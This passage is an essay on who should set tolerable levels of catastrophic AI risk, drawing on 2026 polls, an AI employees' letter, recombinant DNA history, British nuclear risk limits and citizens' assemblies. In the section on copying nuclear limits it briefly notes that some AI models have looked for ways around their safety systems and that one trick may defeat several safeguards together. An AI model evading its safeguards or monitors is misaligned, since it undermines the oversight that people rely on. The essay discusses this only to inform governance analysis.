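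One of Quinnipiac's questions is a better guide to the trend because the pollster had asked it before. In September, 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. The summer's incidents may have made people more worried about human survival, but they don't seem to have changed what people expected from the AI they use.

Most Americans wanted AI to develop more slowly. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), 64% of 2,140 adults thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. When Quinnipiac gave people four options for what American AI companies should do, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping development of powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. Americans also preferred slowing AI to stopping it in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Quinnipiac also found that 86% supported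 making developers meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed them down.

However, people worried about different dangers. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% of respondents worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own.

### Belief in extinction and political priority

Someone can worry about AI without expecting it to kill everyone, and can expect that without wanting politicians to deal with it first. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll by the magazine The Argument that measured the last two separately. Between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27% of 3,008 registered voters said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. Since 25% held the belief without giving AI that priority, we can work out the remaining groups, allowing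 for rounding:

| | AI is a top-two issue | AI is not a top-two issue |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by AI is likely | 2% | 25% |
| Extinction by AI is not likely, or unsure | 4% | 69% |

More than nine in ten voters who thought extinction likely did not rank AI among their top two issues. Most voters who did rank it there did not think extinction likely, so they probably had other reasons, such as concern about jobs or data centres.

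Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. Some may also believe that no government can prevent it, or expect it so far in the future that this month's rent worries them more. Others may have ticked "likely" without much thought. The poll can't distinguish these explanations, and they have different implications for regulation. A voter who feels helpless might strongly support a limit if she thought it would work.

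By September, nearly two-thirds of registered voters called AI and data centres extremely or very important to their vote for Congress, according to a CNN poll reported in The Yeshiva World's *AI ANXIETY* (2026). But CNN asked people to rate the issue on its own, so they could call every issue very important. It also combined AI with data centres, which many people dislike because of their effect on electricity bills. Some of the apparent rise from 6% is probably real, but nobody can tell how much from these two polls.

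Another measure avoids prompting people to think of AI. Since December 2022, Existential Risk Observatory has asked Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years. *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that the share who mentioned AI rose from 7% in the first survey to 24% in December 2025 and 34% in the next survey, in 2026. The surveys use about 300 online participants, and the organisation says the 34% is not very meaningful alone. The upward trend is more convincing.

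AI researchers aren't clearly more alarmed than the public on either measure. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction is 5%, which hardly counts as "likely", and only about 3% of the researchers O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed named existential risk as their greatest worry.

### The employees' letter

The strongest evidence of alarm among experts comes from inside the AI companies. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI developers published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A copy of the list shows that 267 people, nearly a quarter, signed anonymously (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*).

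The letter, which thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints in full, warns that companies may soon automate AI research and that progress could then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing the most advanced AI work, but does not ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause.

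People signed for different reasons. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" and said that survival required a coordinated slowdown. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, said he did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but that someone should have a plan for it. A signature therefore shows that the signer thinks the danger is worth preparing for, but not how likely they think it is.

The signatories may not be typical either. One count, quoted by thezvi, put them at 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, or about 4% of the roughly 26,000 people at the three companies combined. The staff totals came from LinkedIn and presumably include accountants and salespeople. The other 96% may have disagreed with the letter or never seen it. Fear of their employer is less likely to have kept people at OpenAI and Anthropic from signing, since both companies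 endorsed the letter.

Two months later, 77% of respondents to a Quinnipiac poll wanted AI companies to slow down or stop. The public was asking for stronger action on the pace of AI development than the employees had.

Some experts are still much more alarmed than most voters. Evan Hubinger, who works on the problem full time, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which many AI scientists have signed, calls for making the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In June, hardly any voters treated that risk as a global priority. So the experts who are more alarmed than the public are mainly safety researchers and some employees of AI developers, and they differ from the public mostly in how urgently they want the risk of extinction addressed.

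### How the result changes

If two groups are equally cautious and differ only in how alarmed they are, the effect of choosing one over the other depends on which is more alarmed:

| | Experts decide | The public decides |
|---|---|---|
| The public is more alarmed | Laxer rules | Stricter rules |
| Experts are more alarmed | Stricter rules | Laxer rules |

Pew surveys published in 2015 provide an example of each row. Among members of a large American scientific society, 68% thought it was safe to eat food grown with pesticides, compared with 28% of the public. But 87% of them, compared with 50% of the public, said human activity was the main cause of climate change. Deferring to the scientists would have meant lighter rules on pesticides and stricter rules on emissions.

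Whether experts are more alarmed about AI than the public depends on who counts as an expert. The public is more alarmed than the conference speakers Pew surveyed in 2024, but less alarmed than people like Hubinger. If people like Hubinger are the relevant experts, anyone who favoured deferring to scientists on pesticides has an argument for heavy regulation of AI.

Respecting the public can also lead to opposite policies, even if the public's opinions stay the same. A government that acts on people's answers to direct questions would require the independent safety standards that 86% support, but one that acts on voters' priorities would have put almost every other issue ahead of AI in June 2026. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites research that elites and institutions shape policy more than public opinion does when the public considers an issue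 a low priority. A widely supported rule can therefore fail because few people would change their vote over it.

The table also assumes that the more alarmed group wants stricter rules. Suppose an engineer puts the chance of catastrophe from a new system at 10% and would tolerate 15%, while a voter puts it at 5% and would tolerate 1%. The engineer has the higher estimate, but only the voter would refuse to license the system. A regulator who combined the engineer's estimate with the voter's tolerance would also refuse. Polls that measure only how worried people are cannot detect cases like this.

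### Whether each side keeps its principle

Defenders of the technocratic view have not always wanted less regulation. Sunstein complained that the public paid too little attention to indoor radon, and he and Kuran wanted their reforms to expose neglected dangers as well as false alarms. A consistent technocrat should therefore be willing to regulate AI more heavily than voters demand if the best experts recommend it.

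She might doubt AI safety researchers because they have no accident record to work from, disagree with other experts and often have money at stake. Those are good reasons, but they apply equally to experts who say the danger is close to zero. If she dismisses Hubinger's 10% as a guess but quotes Yann LeCun's reassurance as expert opinion, she is choosing which expert to defer to based on the answer she prefers.

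A defender of the democratic view has a similar problem. Suppose he argued in the 1980s that people near a waste dump had the right to reject it, and now finds that most voters give little thought to extinction by AI. He can say that the public has authority over how much risk to tolerate, but not over estimates of how large the risk is. On this view, voters who ignore the danger because they think it is impossible have not decided to accept it. This is reasonable, but he must also apply it to voters who demand a ban because they wrongly think extinction is certain.

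Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that extinction was the least effective theme, while jobs and children were the most effective. They recommend that campaigners talk about everyday harms to create public demand for rules that would reduce AI's risks. Campaigners can honestly tell parents that chatbots have harmed children, but a parent who then asks for regulation hasn't said what chance of extinction she would tolerate. A campaigner who counts her as a supporter of limits on superintelligence is presenting the experts' priorities as the public's.

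People who want to treat AI differently from pesticides need a principle that they could have stated before knowing which side was more worried.

### Letting the more cautious group prevail

One option is to let either experts or the public block a technology. A 2025 statement on superintelligence comes close to this. According to The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI*, the statement demands a moratorium until scientists agree that superintelligence can be safe and controllable and the public broadly consents to it. The rule seems reasonable when a mistake would be permanent, and it doesn't favour either group in advance.

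Vaccines are a counterexample to the rule that regulators should side with the more cautious group. In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield published a paper linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism. Specialists overwhelmingly still thought the vaccine was safe, but many parents became afraid of it. Siding with the parents would have meant withdrawing the vaccine, and more children would have caught measles. The parents were more cautious about the vaccine and the doctors about measles, so a regulator can't tell which group is more cautious without first deciding which danger matters more.

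Giving two groups a veto also blocks more harmless technologies. If each group would wrongly object to one in five harmless technologies, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they would block 36%. That may be acceptable for avoiding extinction, since people can usually reconsider a harmless technology later, but it would be a very bad way to regulate medicines.

### Treating refusal and unconcern differently

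A second principle, which follows fairly naturally from the consent argument, is that people may refuse a risk, but their lack of concern doesn't count as consent. A patient who doesn't object to an operation has not accepted the risk of blindness if the surgeon never mentioned it. On this principle, a government should listen when residents reject a waste dump, but should not take voters' indifference to AI as permission to endanger them.

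But unconcern can be an informed choice. Suppose a woman who lives alone tests her house for radon and finds a level slightly above the official guideline. She reads about the extra risk of lung cancer, decides it is small, and buys a new kitchen instead of a ventilation system. If officials forced her to install the system because they believed unconcern is never consent, they would override her considered judgment about her own life.

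The principle is more plausible if it covers only people who don't understand a risk or have no practical way to object to it. Most voters probably fall into that group for catastrophic AI risk. The 25% who think extinction likely but give AI a low priority are a harder case, because they have at least heard of the danger. But a list of someone's top two issues doesn't show which risks they would accept. A voter can rank the cost of living and health care above nuclear safety without agreeing to live near a leaking reactor.

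### Following the better-calibrated group

The third possibility is to follow whoever is better calibrated. Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, and so on for other probabilities. Regulators would then follow the experts on some hazards and the public on others, depending on each group's record.

A dam is again the counterexample. Suppose its engineers, whose past estimates have been excellent, put the yearly chance of collapse at 1 in 10,000. The people living below it guess 1 in 100, which is far too high, and would accept at most 1 in 100,000. After the engineers explain their figures, the residents believe them but still refuse to accept the risk, and the engineers' better calibration does not make that refusal a mistake.

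Calibration can help decide whose estimate to use if there is a record of forecasts to check, but there cannot be such a record for extinction. If humanity survives to 2100, that outcome will be almost as consistent with a forecast of a 3% chance of extinction as with a forecast of 0.4%.

### Recombinant DNA

Biologists faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when they learned to combine DNA from different species. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, phoned to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people, and Berg postponed the experiment. Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed that copying foreign genes in bacteria was quite easy, so many more laboratories could soon attempt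 such work.

In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the experiments that worried the group most. These included giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics and inserting DNA from animal viruses. The group admitted in the letter that nobody had demonstrated any danger. Few people outside biology had heard of recombinant DNA, so the experts were more alarmed than the public. As far as anyone knows, scientists observed the moratorium.

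About 150 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what to do next. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched the estimated danger. For riskier experiments, researchers would use sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. Some experiments would remain off limits. The organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. Senator Edward Kennedy praised the scientists for thinking about the consequences of their work, but complained that they alone had decided to impose and then lift the moratorium.

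In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned the Asilomar recommendations into detailed guidelines. By then, alarm had begun to shift from scientists to the public. Harvard University wanted to build a laboratory for moderately risky experiments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and the city's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, warned that scientists there might create an incurable disease or "even a monster". Most molecular biologists thought the guidelines were strict enough, but some distinguished scientists, including the Harvard Nobel laureate George Wald, sided with the mayor.

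The city council asked for a temporary halt to the riskier work and had the city manager appoint a review board of local residents. Its members included a structural engineer, a doctor, a nurse and a former mayor who sold heating oil, and none of them did recombinant DNA research. They spent about four months and more than 100 hours on the question, and watched scientists from both sides cross-examine each other in a mock trial.

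In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead. It largely accepted the NIH guidelines but added conditions, such as better safety training, health monitoring for laboratory workers and a city committee to oversee the work. The board wrote that such decisions "must not be adjudicated within the inner circles of the scientific establishment". The council made the conditions law the next month.

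Later experiments showed that the bacteria were much less dangerous than Berg and his colleagues had feared, and from 1979 the NIH relaxed its rules in stages. James Watson later regretted signing the 1974 letter. The scientists' first estimates of the risk were probably too high, but Vellucci was further from the truth than they were.

None of the three principles would have worked well throughout. Letting the more cautious group prevail would have supported the moratorium in 1974, but might have kept Harvard's laboratory closed in 1977. Calibration would not have helped in 1974, because nobody had a record of predicting escapes of engineered bacteria. The principle about unconcern did better at first, because the scientists were right not to treat the public's silence as permission. But once the residents were concerned, it offered no way to decide whether they should refuse permission.

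The board succeeded partly because it took most of its risk estimate from experts and decided for itself which extra precautions the city should require. Those precautions evidently did not drive researchers away, since Cambridge became a world centre of biotechnology. The moratorium also caused little disruption. It stopped certain experiments for about seven months, and much of the disruption fell on the scientists who had proposed it.

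AI differs in ways that make this history less encouraging. Government grants paid for most of the DNA research, so the NIH could enforce its guidelines by withholding money, but private investors pay for frontier AI. Berg's readers could postpone an experiment, whereas the signatories of the 2026 letter wrote that every AI company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. A review board can spend four months reviewing a laboratory that nobody has built yet, but it might still be hearing evidence on one AI model when the next one comes out.

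### Climate change

Climate scientists have been more alarmed than the public for decades, and Washington State shows how a government can act in that situation. Its voters rejected a carbon tax in 2016 and a carbon fee in 2018. Some opponents disliked the cost or the way the state would spend the money, so those votes don't show that people were content with global warming. The legislature passed a law capping emissions in 2021. Opponents forced a vote on repealing it in 2024, and about 62% of voters chose to keep it.

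A legislature could adopt a strict limit on AI before most voters cared about the subject, and voters could repeal it later if they found it too costly.

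## Ways of sharing the decision between experts and the public

People on both sides of the dispute often suggest that experts should estimate AI risk and the public or its representatives should decide how much to tolerate. Britain tried something like this for nuclear power in the 1980s, and its safety regulator published the risk limits and the reasons for them.

### Britain's limits for nuclear power

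In the early 1980s, Britain's state electricity company wanted to build a new type of reactor, Sizewell B, on the Suffolk coast. Frank Layfield, a planning lawyer, held a public inquiry from January 1983 to March 1985, according to Statewatch's *Sizewell B Public Inquiry*. His 3,000-page report recommended building the reactor, as The Scientist reported in *Panel Backs New British Reactor*. But Layfield thought people had too little information to understand how the government regulated nuclear safety. He wrote that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk", and asked the Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator, to publish guidelines on tolerable risk that the public, experts and Parliament could discuss.

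Before the Health and Safety Executive published *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992), people had mostly left judgments about what risk is tolerable to experts, some of whom thought that public discussion would only provoke objections. In the report, the executive wrote that these judgments are "not matters for experts alone", because they belong to the people who have to bear the risks.

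It also distinguished tolerating a risk from accepting it. People accept a risk if they are content to leave it roughly as it is. They tolerate one for the sake of some benefit, and expect somebody to control it and keep trying to reduce it. The 1992 edition gives these limits:

| Yearly chance of death | What the limit covers | Where the figure came from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The most that any large group of workers should face | Roughly what miners, roofers and offshore oil workers already faced |
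| 1 in 10,000 | The most that any member of the public should face from a large industrial plant | Ten times stricter than the workers' limit, and about the average risk of dying on the roads |
| 1 in 100,000 | A benchmark for new nuclear power stations | A proposal from a later public inquiry |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | A level so low that further spending on safety is not worthwhile | About the risk of electrocution at home |

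Most of these figures rest on Starr's revealed preference method and share its main weakness, which is that people may accept a risk only because they have no alternative, as when a roofer can't find a safer job. But the executive made the public's limit only ten times stricter than the workers', far short of Starr's ratio of about 1,000. Its officials chose the factor of ten as a value judgment and offered no calculation for it.

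The public contributed in two ways. The executive published its document on 4 February 1988, according to Hansard (1988), the official record of Parliament, took comments until 6 May, and then published them. More importantly, Michael Barnes, another lawyer, examined the limits at a public inquiry into a proposed nuclear station at Hinkley Point. Barnes wanted a limit of 1 in 100,000 for the public. The executive kept 1 in 10,000 for industry in general but adopted his figure for new nuclear stations, so the inquiry made the standard for those stations ten times stricter.

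However, a working group under the executive's director general chose the figures, and nobody asked a random sample of the population what risk they would tolerate. Most of the group's outside advisers were specialists in safety, radiation or pollution. The limits also came too late for Sizewell B, the reactor that had prompted them. The government approved it in March 1987, and in December the guidelines were still only planned for the new year (Hansard, 1987).

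The executive wrote that Parliament and the public should weigh the benefits of nuclear power against the risks. Britain therefore divided the decision among three groups. Specialists estimated the risk, officials proposed limits after public discussion, and politicians decided whether the country should have nuclear power.

### What regulators would need to know to copy this for AI

A British inspector can compare a power station with these limits because engineers know how its parts fail. They estimate how often each pump or valve breaks, trace which combinations of failures would release radiation, and add up the chances. The executive concluded that human error would raise the chance of a large release less than tenfold, and that the chance at a modern station was well below 1 in 100,000 a year.

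For AI, a regulator would need similar failure rates for safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests and monitors that watch what a model does. The regulator would also need to know whether the safeguards fail independently. Suppose a model has three safeguards and each fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are unrelated, all three fail together once in a million attempts. But if a single trick defeats all three once in every 1,000 attempts, the true rate is about 1 in 1,000. Nuclear engineers have the same problem, because a fire or a confused operator can disable several systems at once. Unlike the equipment in a nuclear plant, however, some AI models have looked for ways around their safety systems.

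She would also have to decide what the limit covers. In 1988 the executive thought one accident in 10,000 years, killing 100 to 1,000 people, was just tolerable for a whole programme of new reactors. By 1992 it had given up on a limit for the whole programme and settled for limits on each plant, because nobody knew how risky future designs would be and competing companies would propose stations one at a time. But the risks still add up. If 35 reactors each had a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of a large release, the chance of one somewhere in the country would be about 1 in 2,900 a year. AI has the same problem because several developers release several models a year, in more than one country.

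Britain's limits would not suit catastrophic AI risk even if regulators could estimate that risk perfectly. The limit of a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year applies to the people most exposed to a plant, who are usually few. If 1,000 neighbours all faced that risk, one of them would die every ten years on average. If everyone in the world faced it from AI, the expected toll would be 800,000 deaths a year. Matching the plant's toll would require a chance of extinction of 1 in 80 billion a year, which no test could confirm. A regulator could therefore copy Britain's procedure but would need new limits.

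She would have little to compare them with, because no society has knowingly settled on a tolerable chance of human extinction. For large accidents, the executive looked at two risks that people had argued about and decided to live with. The chemical and oil works on Canvey Island had about a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties, and the designers of the Thames Barrier had to keep the chance of a tide overtopping it below 1 in 1,000 a year.

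At the AI Action Summit, experts convened by the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD discussed whether AI could borrow limits from nuclear power and aviation. Some doubted it, because frontier AI is new, changes constantly and has too many uses. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing limits for it. That is a fair reason to start the discussion early, but Britain had decades of operating records by the time it published these limits, 32 years after opening its first nuclear power station in 1956.

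### What AI experts think about who should decide

For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked experts how governments and companies should set limits for AI. The researchers came from the OECD, Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI. They invited 379 people in autumn 2024. Of these, 166 took part, but only about 125 answered the questions about who should decide. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

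| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| **Who should set limits?** | |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Companies alone | −1.43 |
| **Who should give input?** | |
| Academic and research institutions | 1.43 |
| AI companies | 1.12 |
| The people most affected | 1.04 |
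| The public | 0.66 |
| **What should risk thresholds rest on?** | |
| Expert opinion | 0.63 |
| Limits from other industries | 0.61 |
| Cost-benefit analysis | 0.59 |
| Risks that people accept in everyday life | −0.02 |

The respondents were experts, and many worked for the kind of institution they scored highest for input. Some warned that the public lacks the technical knowledge to contribute. That objection makes sense for a limit on computing power, one of the kinds of limit in the survey, but much less for a decision about how many deaths to risk. Participants gave a single answer about input that covered every kind of limit, so we can't infer from their score for the public what they think about risk tolerance in particular.

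The scores on justification are also slightly odd. Participants favoured borrowing limits from other industries but were neutral about basing them on the risks people accept every day, even though Britain largely set its nuclear limits that way. Their doubts about everyday risks are reasonable, but they are no reason to ignore what people say when asked directly. The options did not include asking people directly.

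The statement that conflicts of interest can influence how limits are set had the second-highest score in the survey (1.54), and the statement that companies would play down risks scored 1.44. Participants still wanted input from companies more than from the people most affected, probably for the companies' technical knowledge. But a company on a panel that sets limits would vote on its own limit. Schuett and colleagues leave open how such panels should work.

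Alongside the survey, the researchers held a public consultation with 45 participants. They advertised it by email and LinkedIn and asked questions such as how useful thresholds for computing power are. Eleven of the 45 recommended the same research paper on risk thresholds, so most were probably specialists too.

### Asking people what chance of catastrophe they would accept

An Australian survey of 933 people provides some of the clearest figures on what the public would tolerate. Noetel (2026) describes it in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*. Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, helped run the survey and argues for stricter regulation.

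- 94% wanted AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the chance of dying is about 1 in 30 million per flight.
- Half would not accept even a 1% chance of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.
- 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support waiting 50 years.

These answers are hard to combine into one limit. A 1% chance is 300,000 times the risk of a single flight. If the same people answered both questions, at least 44% of them asked for aviation's standard of safety but did not reject a 1% chance of catastrophe for a large enough reward. They may have taken "aviation safety" to mean careful testing and inspection, not a number. It is also reasonable to tolerate more risk for a larger benefit. But a campaigner could accurately quote the first answer and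 a developer the second.

The survey gives some idea of how much risk people will accept. Half of this sample would refuse a gamble with a 1% risk, while several heads of AI companies seem willing to take it at much worse odds. The survey does not show whether those who refused would accept a risk of 1 in 1,000 or no risk at all. Noetel's headline figure of 4,000 is less reliable, because it compares aviation's accident record with forecasts that put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 anywhere from 2% to 12%.

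Economists have tried to calculate an acceptable level of risk instead of asking people for one. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers how much risk of doom a benevolent planner would accept for the faster growth that AI might bring. Such calculations depend heavily on assumptions about what people value. In a model by Charles Jones of Stanford, the acceptable chance of extinction falls from about one in three to almost nothing if extra income is assumed to lose its value a little faster as people get richer. Economists can calculate the result of each assumption, but someone else has to decide which one describes the people at risk.

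### Legislatures, agencies and direct votes

Any method of choosing a limit has to cope with four problems, which head the columns of this table.

| Method | Experts disagree | Experts have interests | Developers accept more risk | The public is less alarmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Can choose openly which estimate to plan for | Open to lobbying | Answers to voters, but not to foreigners | Can act first, but may win few votes by it |
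| Agency with public comment | Can pay specialists to compare the estimates | Hears mostly from companies | Can impose a stricter limit if the law allows | Can act if it already has the power |
| Direct vote | Gives voters little time to study the dispute | Open to expensive campaigns | Gives each voter an equal say | May never take place |
| Citizens' assembly | Can question both sides | Has no company members, but may rely on company evidence | Roughly resembles the population | Learns about the risk before deciding |
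| Deliberative poll | Can question both sides | Has the same weakness as an assembly | Resembles the population more closely | Shows how far information changes people's concern |

A legislature has the strongest claim to set a national limit because it can make law and voters can replace its members. Its main weakness is that it may avoid naming a number, because a politician who votes to accept a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster can expect an opponent to use that figure in an advertisement. The frontier AI bills before Congress appear not to include such a number.

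Legislatures often pass such questions to agencies. In the United States, an agency usually has to publish a draft rule, invite comments from anyone and respond to the important ones. The people who comment are rarely typical of the public. Jason and Susan Webb Yackee studied 40 federal rules in 2006 and found that businesses sent 57% of the comments and public interest groups sent 6%. The number of comments is also a poor guide to public opinion. In 2017 an American agency received about 22 million comments on internet regulation, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Comments are most useful for finding mistakes in a rule, as at Hinkley Point, where a critic could argue with the regulator's reasoning in detail.

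Direct votes give everyone a say, but usually on a yes-or-no question. On 3 November 2026 Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centres in ten states, by CNBC's count. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). A local vote is a good method for deciding about those harms because the voters are the people who would be exposed to them.

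The same votes barely address catastrophic risk. If a town rejects a data centre, it may be built in the next county instead, and the models will be no safer. If enough towns refused, AI might slow down, which would please people who fear extinction, but the towns would have refused for other reasons. Companies can also spend heavily on such campaigns. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other firms spent about $200 million on a California ballot measure that let them treat their drivers as contractors rather than employees, and won with 59% of the vote.

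### Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls

A citizens' assembly is a group of perhaps 50 to 200 people, chosen by lottery to resemble the population, who hear evidence over several weekends and make recommendations. A deliberative poll is usually larger and doesn't require the group to agree. Researchers survey a random sample, brief them, let them talk in small groups and question experts, and then repeat the survey.

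*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are exceptionally well suited to judging how much risk a society is prepared to bear, which seldom requires them to diagnose an urgent technical failure. Dividing the work this way also answers much of the worry about speed. An assembly could not review each new model before its release, but it would not need to, because a risk tolerance can stay the same while the estimates change. For example, experts still cite Britain's nuclear limits more than three decades after they were published.

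In 2017 South Korea's government paused work on two half-built nuclear reactors and used a deliberative poll of citizens to settle whether to finish them. The 471 people who completed the process studied briefing materials for about a month and then met for three days. Support for finishing the reactors rose from 37% to 60%, and opposition from 28% to 40%, as the undecided made up their minds. The government finished the reactors, although it had come to power promising to scrap them. Both sides had a chance to persuade the participants, and neither could simply dismiss the result as uninformed.

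Nobody has yet shared the decision between experts and the public for catastrophic AI risk. *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* (Zhang, 2024) describes what it calls the first national public assembly on AI governance, held in the United States. Several larger or more official exercises have followed.

| Exercise | Who took part | Subject | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|
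| US Public Assembly on High Risk AI, reported in 2024 | 40 people, online | Risky uses of AI | Recommendations from a university project |
| Meta and Stanford forum, reported in 2024 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | How chatbots should behave | Advice to Meta |
| Belgian citizens' panel, 2024 | 60 people chosen by lottery, over three weekends | AI policy in the European Union | Recommendations to the government |
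| Taiwanese assembly, 2024 | About 450 people, after texts to 200,000 random numbers | Online fraud that uses AI | A law making platforms check who pays for advertisements |
| Engaged California, 2026 | Any resident who wished to | AI policy in the state | A report to guide the governor's policies |

None of these exercises produced a figure for the chance of catastrophe that people would accept. The Stanford researchers measured opinions before and after discussion, and many ended up with a more favourable view of AI. But the participants discussed chatbots, so we can learn little from their answers about how people would react to a briefing on extinction. Taiwan's assembly had the clearest effect on the law. It dealt with a familiar crime, and the minister who organised it wanted to act.

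California's consultation was the most open of the five and probably the least representative. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the themes with the most support: holding companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use. A regulator could not derive a limit from any of these. People who volunteer to discuss AI may also differ greatly from those who don't. When Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before a Harvard event on AI risk, the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at about 50%. That is ten times the median among AI researchers, who were asked a slightly different question.

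An assembly chosen by lottery avoids most of this problem, but its advice may have no effect. In France, 150 citizens spent nine months on proposals to cut greenhouse gas emissions, which President Macron had promised to pass on "without filter". His government weakened or dropped many of them, and the citizens later rated its response 3.3 out of 10 on average. A legislature could bind itself more firmly by promising in advance to hold a public vote on the assembly's limit and to explain any change it made.

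Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* suggests a way to give such a body some power without creating a new regulator. Randomly selected citizens would approve a few constitutions, the documents that set out the values a model should follow, and developers would have to adopt one to win federal contracts. The government could attach a risk limit to contracts in the same way, though this would hardly affect companies that sell little to it.

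A national assembly also leaves out foreigners, who would die in the same catastrophe. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, propose a global assembly independent of companies and governments. They think rivals would slow down together if each could trust the others to do so. Outside evaluators can help, but they currently judge models against limits the companies define, which will not reassure a competitor, let alone China. An assembly that represented humanity might be a more credible judge. It would still have to persuade the Chinese and American governments that nobody had rigged its membership or its evidence, and it would have no way to punish a company that ignored it.

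The other difficulty with a global process is time. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* describes meetings in as many countries as possible, ideally combined with local referendums, but concedes that there may not be enough time left to organise them. A regional assembly can move faster. In November 2026, about 150 Europeans finished three months of discussion on strengthening democracy and gave the European Commission 23 recommendations, according to AiSeek's *Citizens' panel delivers 23 recommendations on democratic resilience* (2026). The EU could use the same procedure to ask about AI.

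### Who writes the questions and the briefing

Whoever frames a question can largely determine the answer. Sweden's 1980 referendum on nuclear power offered three options, all of which would eventually phase it out, so voters who wanted to keep it permanently could not vote for that. The result did not settle the matter, and Sweden still has nuclear reactors.

Organisers could easily steer an AI assembly in the same way, without lying. Trippenbach and colleagues found that people respond more to messages about jobs than to messages about extinction, so organisers who spent the first weekend on job losses might get demands for strict rules from people who had barely considered catastrophe. Starting with cures for cancer instead might lead to a much higher risk tolerance.

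Experts would have to write most of the briefing, so their disagreements and interests would still shape what the assembly reads. If a company supplied the only evidence on its unreleased models, the briefing could present that company's view of the risk as fact. It would be better to have worried and sceptical experts each write part of the briefing, require both to declare their interests, and let assembly members call their own witnesses. The Cambridge review board did something similar in 1976 when it had scientists cross-examine each other.

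Software for summarising the discussion can also distort it. Large consultations produce more comments than officials can read, so organisers may use AI models to sort them. Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late* cites an Economist comparison of 25 leading models with surveys of people in 88 countries. Some models gave more secular or more individualist answers than any society surveyed. Such a model might file an unusual religious objection under "other". Organisers could check for this by having people read a random sample of the comments and compare their summary with the software's.

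The assembly's questions should separate how much risk is tolerable from how large the risk is. Organisers could ask what yearly chance of AI killing a million people members would permit, what benefits would justify a higher chance, and what should happen if experts' estimates differ by a factor of 100. Asking whether AI is too dangerous would combine the two issues. Organisers should ask these questions before members know which answers would allow a particular model. Members should also decide how cautious evaluators must be in doubtful cases, because estimating risk involves value judgments too.

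Organisers can measure how much the framing matters. They could choose two assemblies by lottery, give them the same questions, and have different people write the briefings. If one proposed a limit of 1 in 100,000 and the other 1 in 200,000, a legislature could choose either with some confidence. If the limits differed a thousandfold, the people who wrote the briefings might have had more influence than the citizens.
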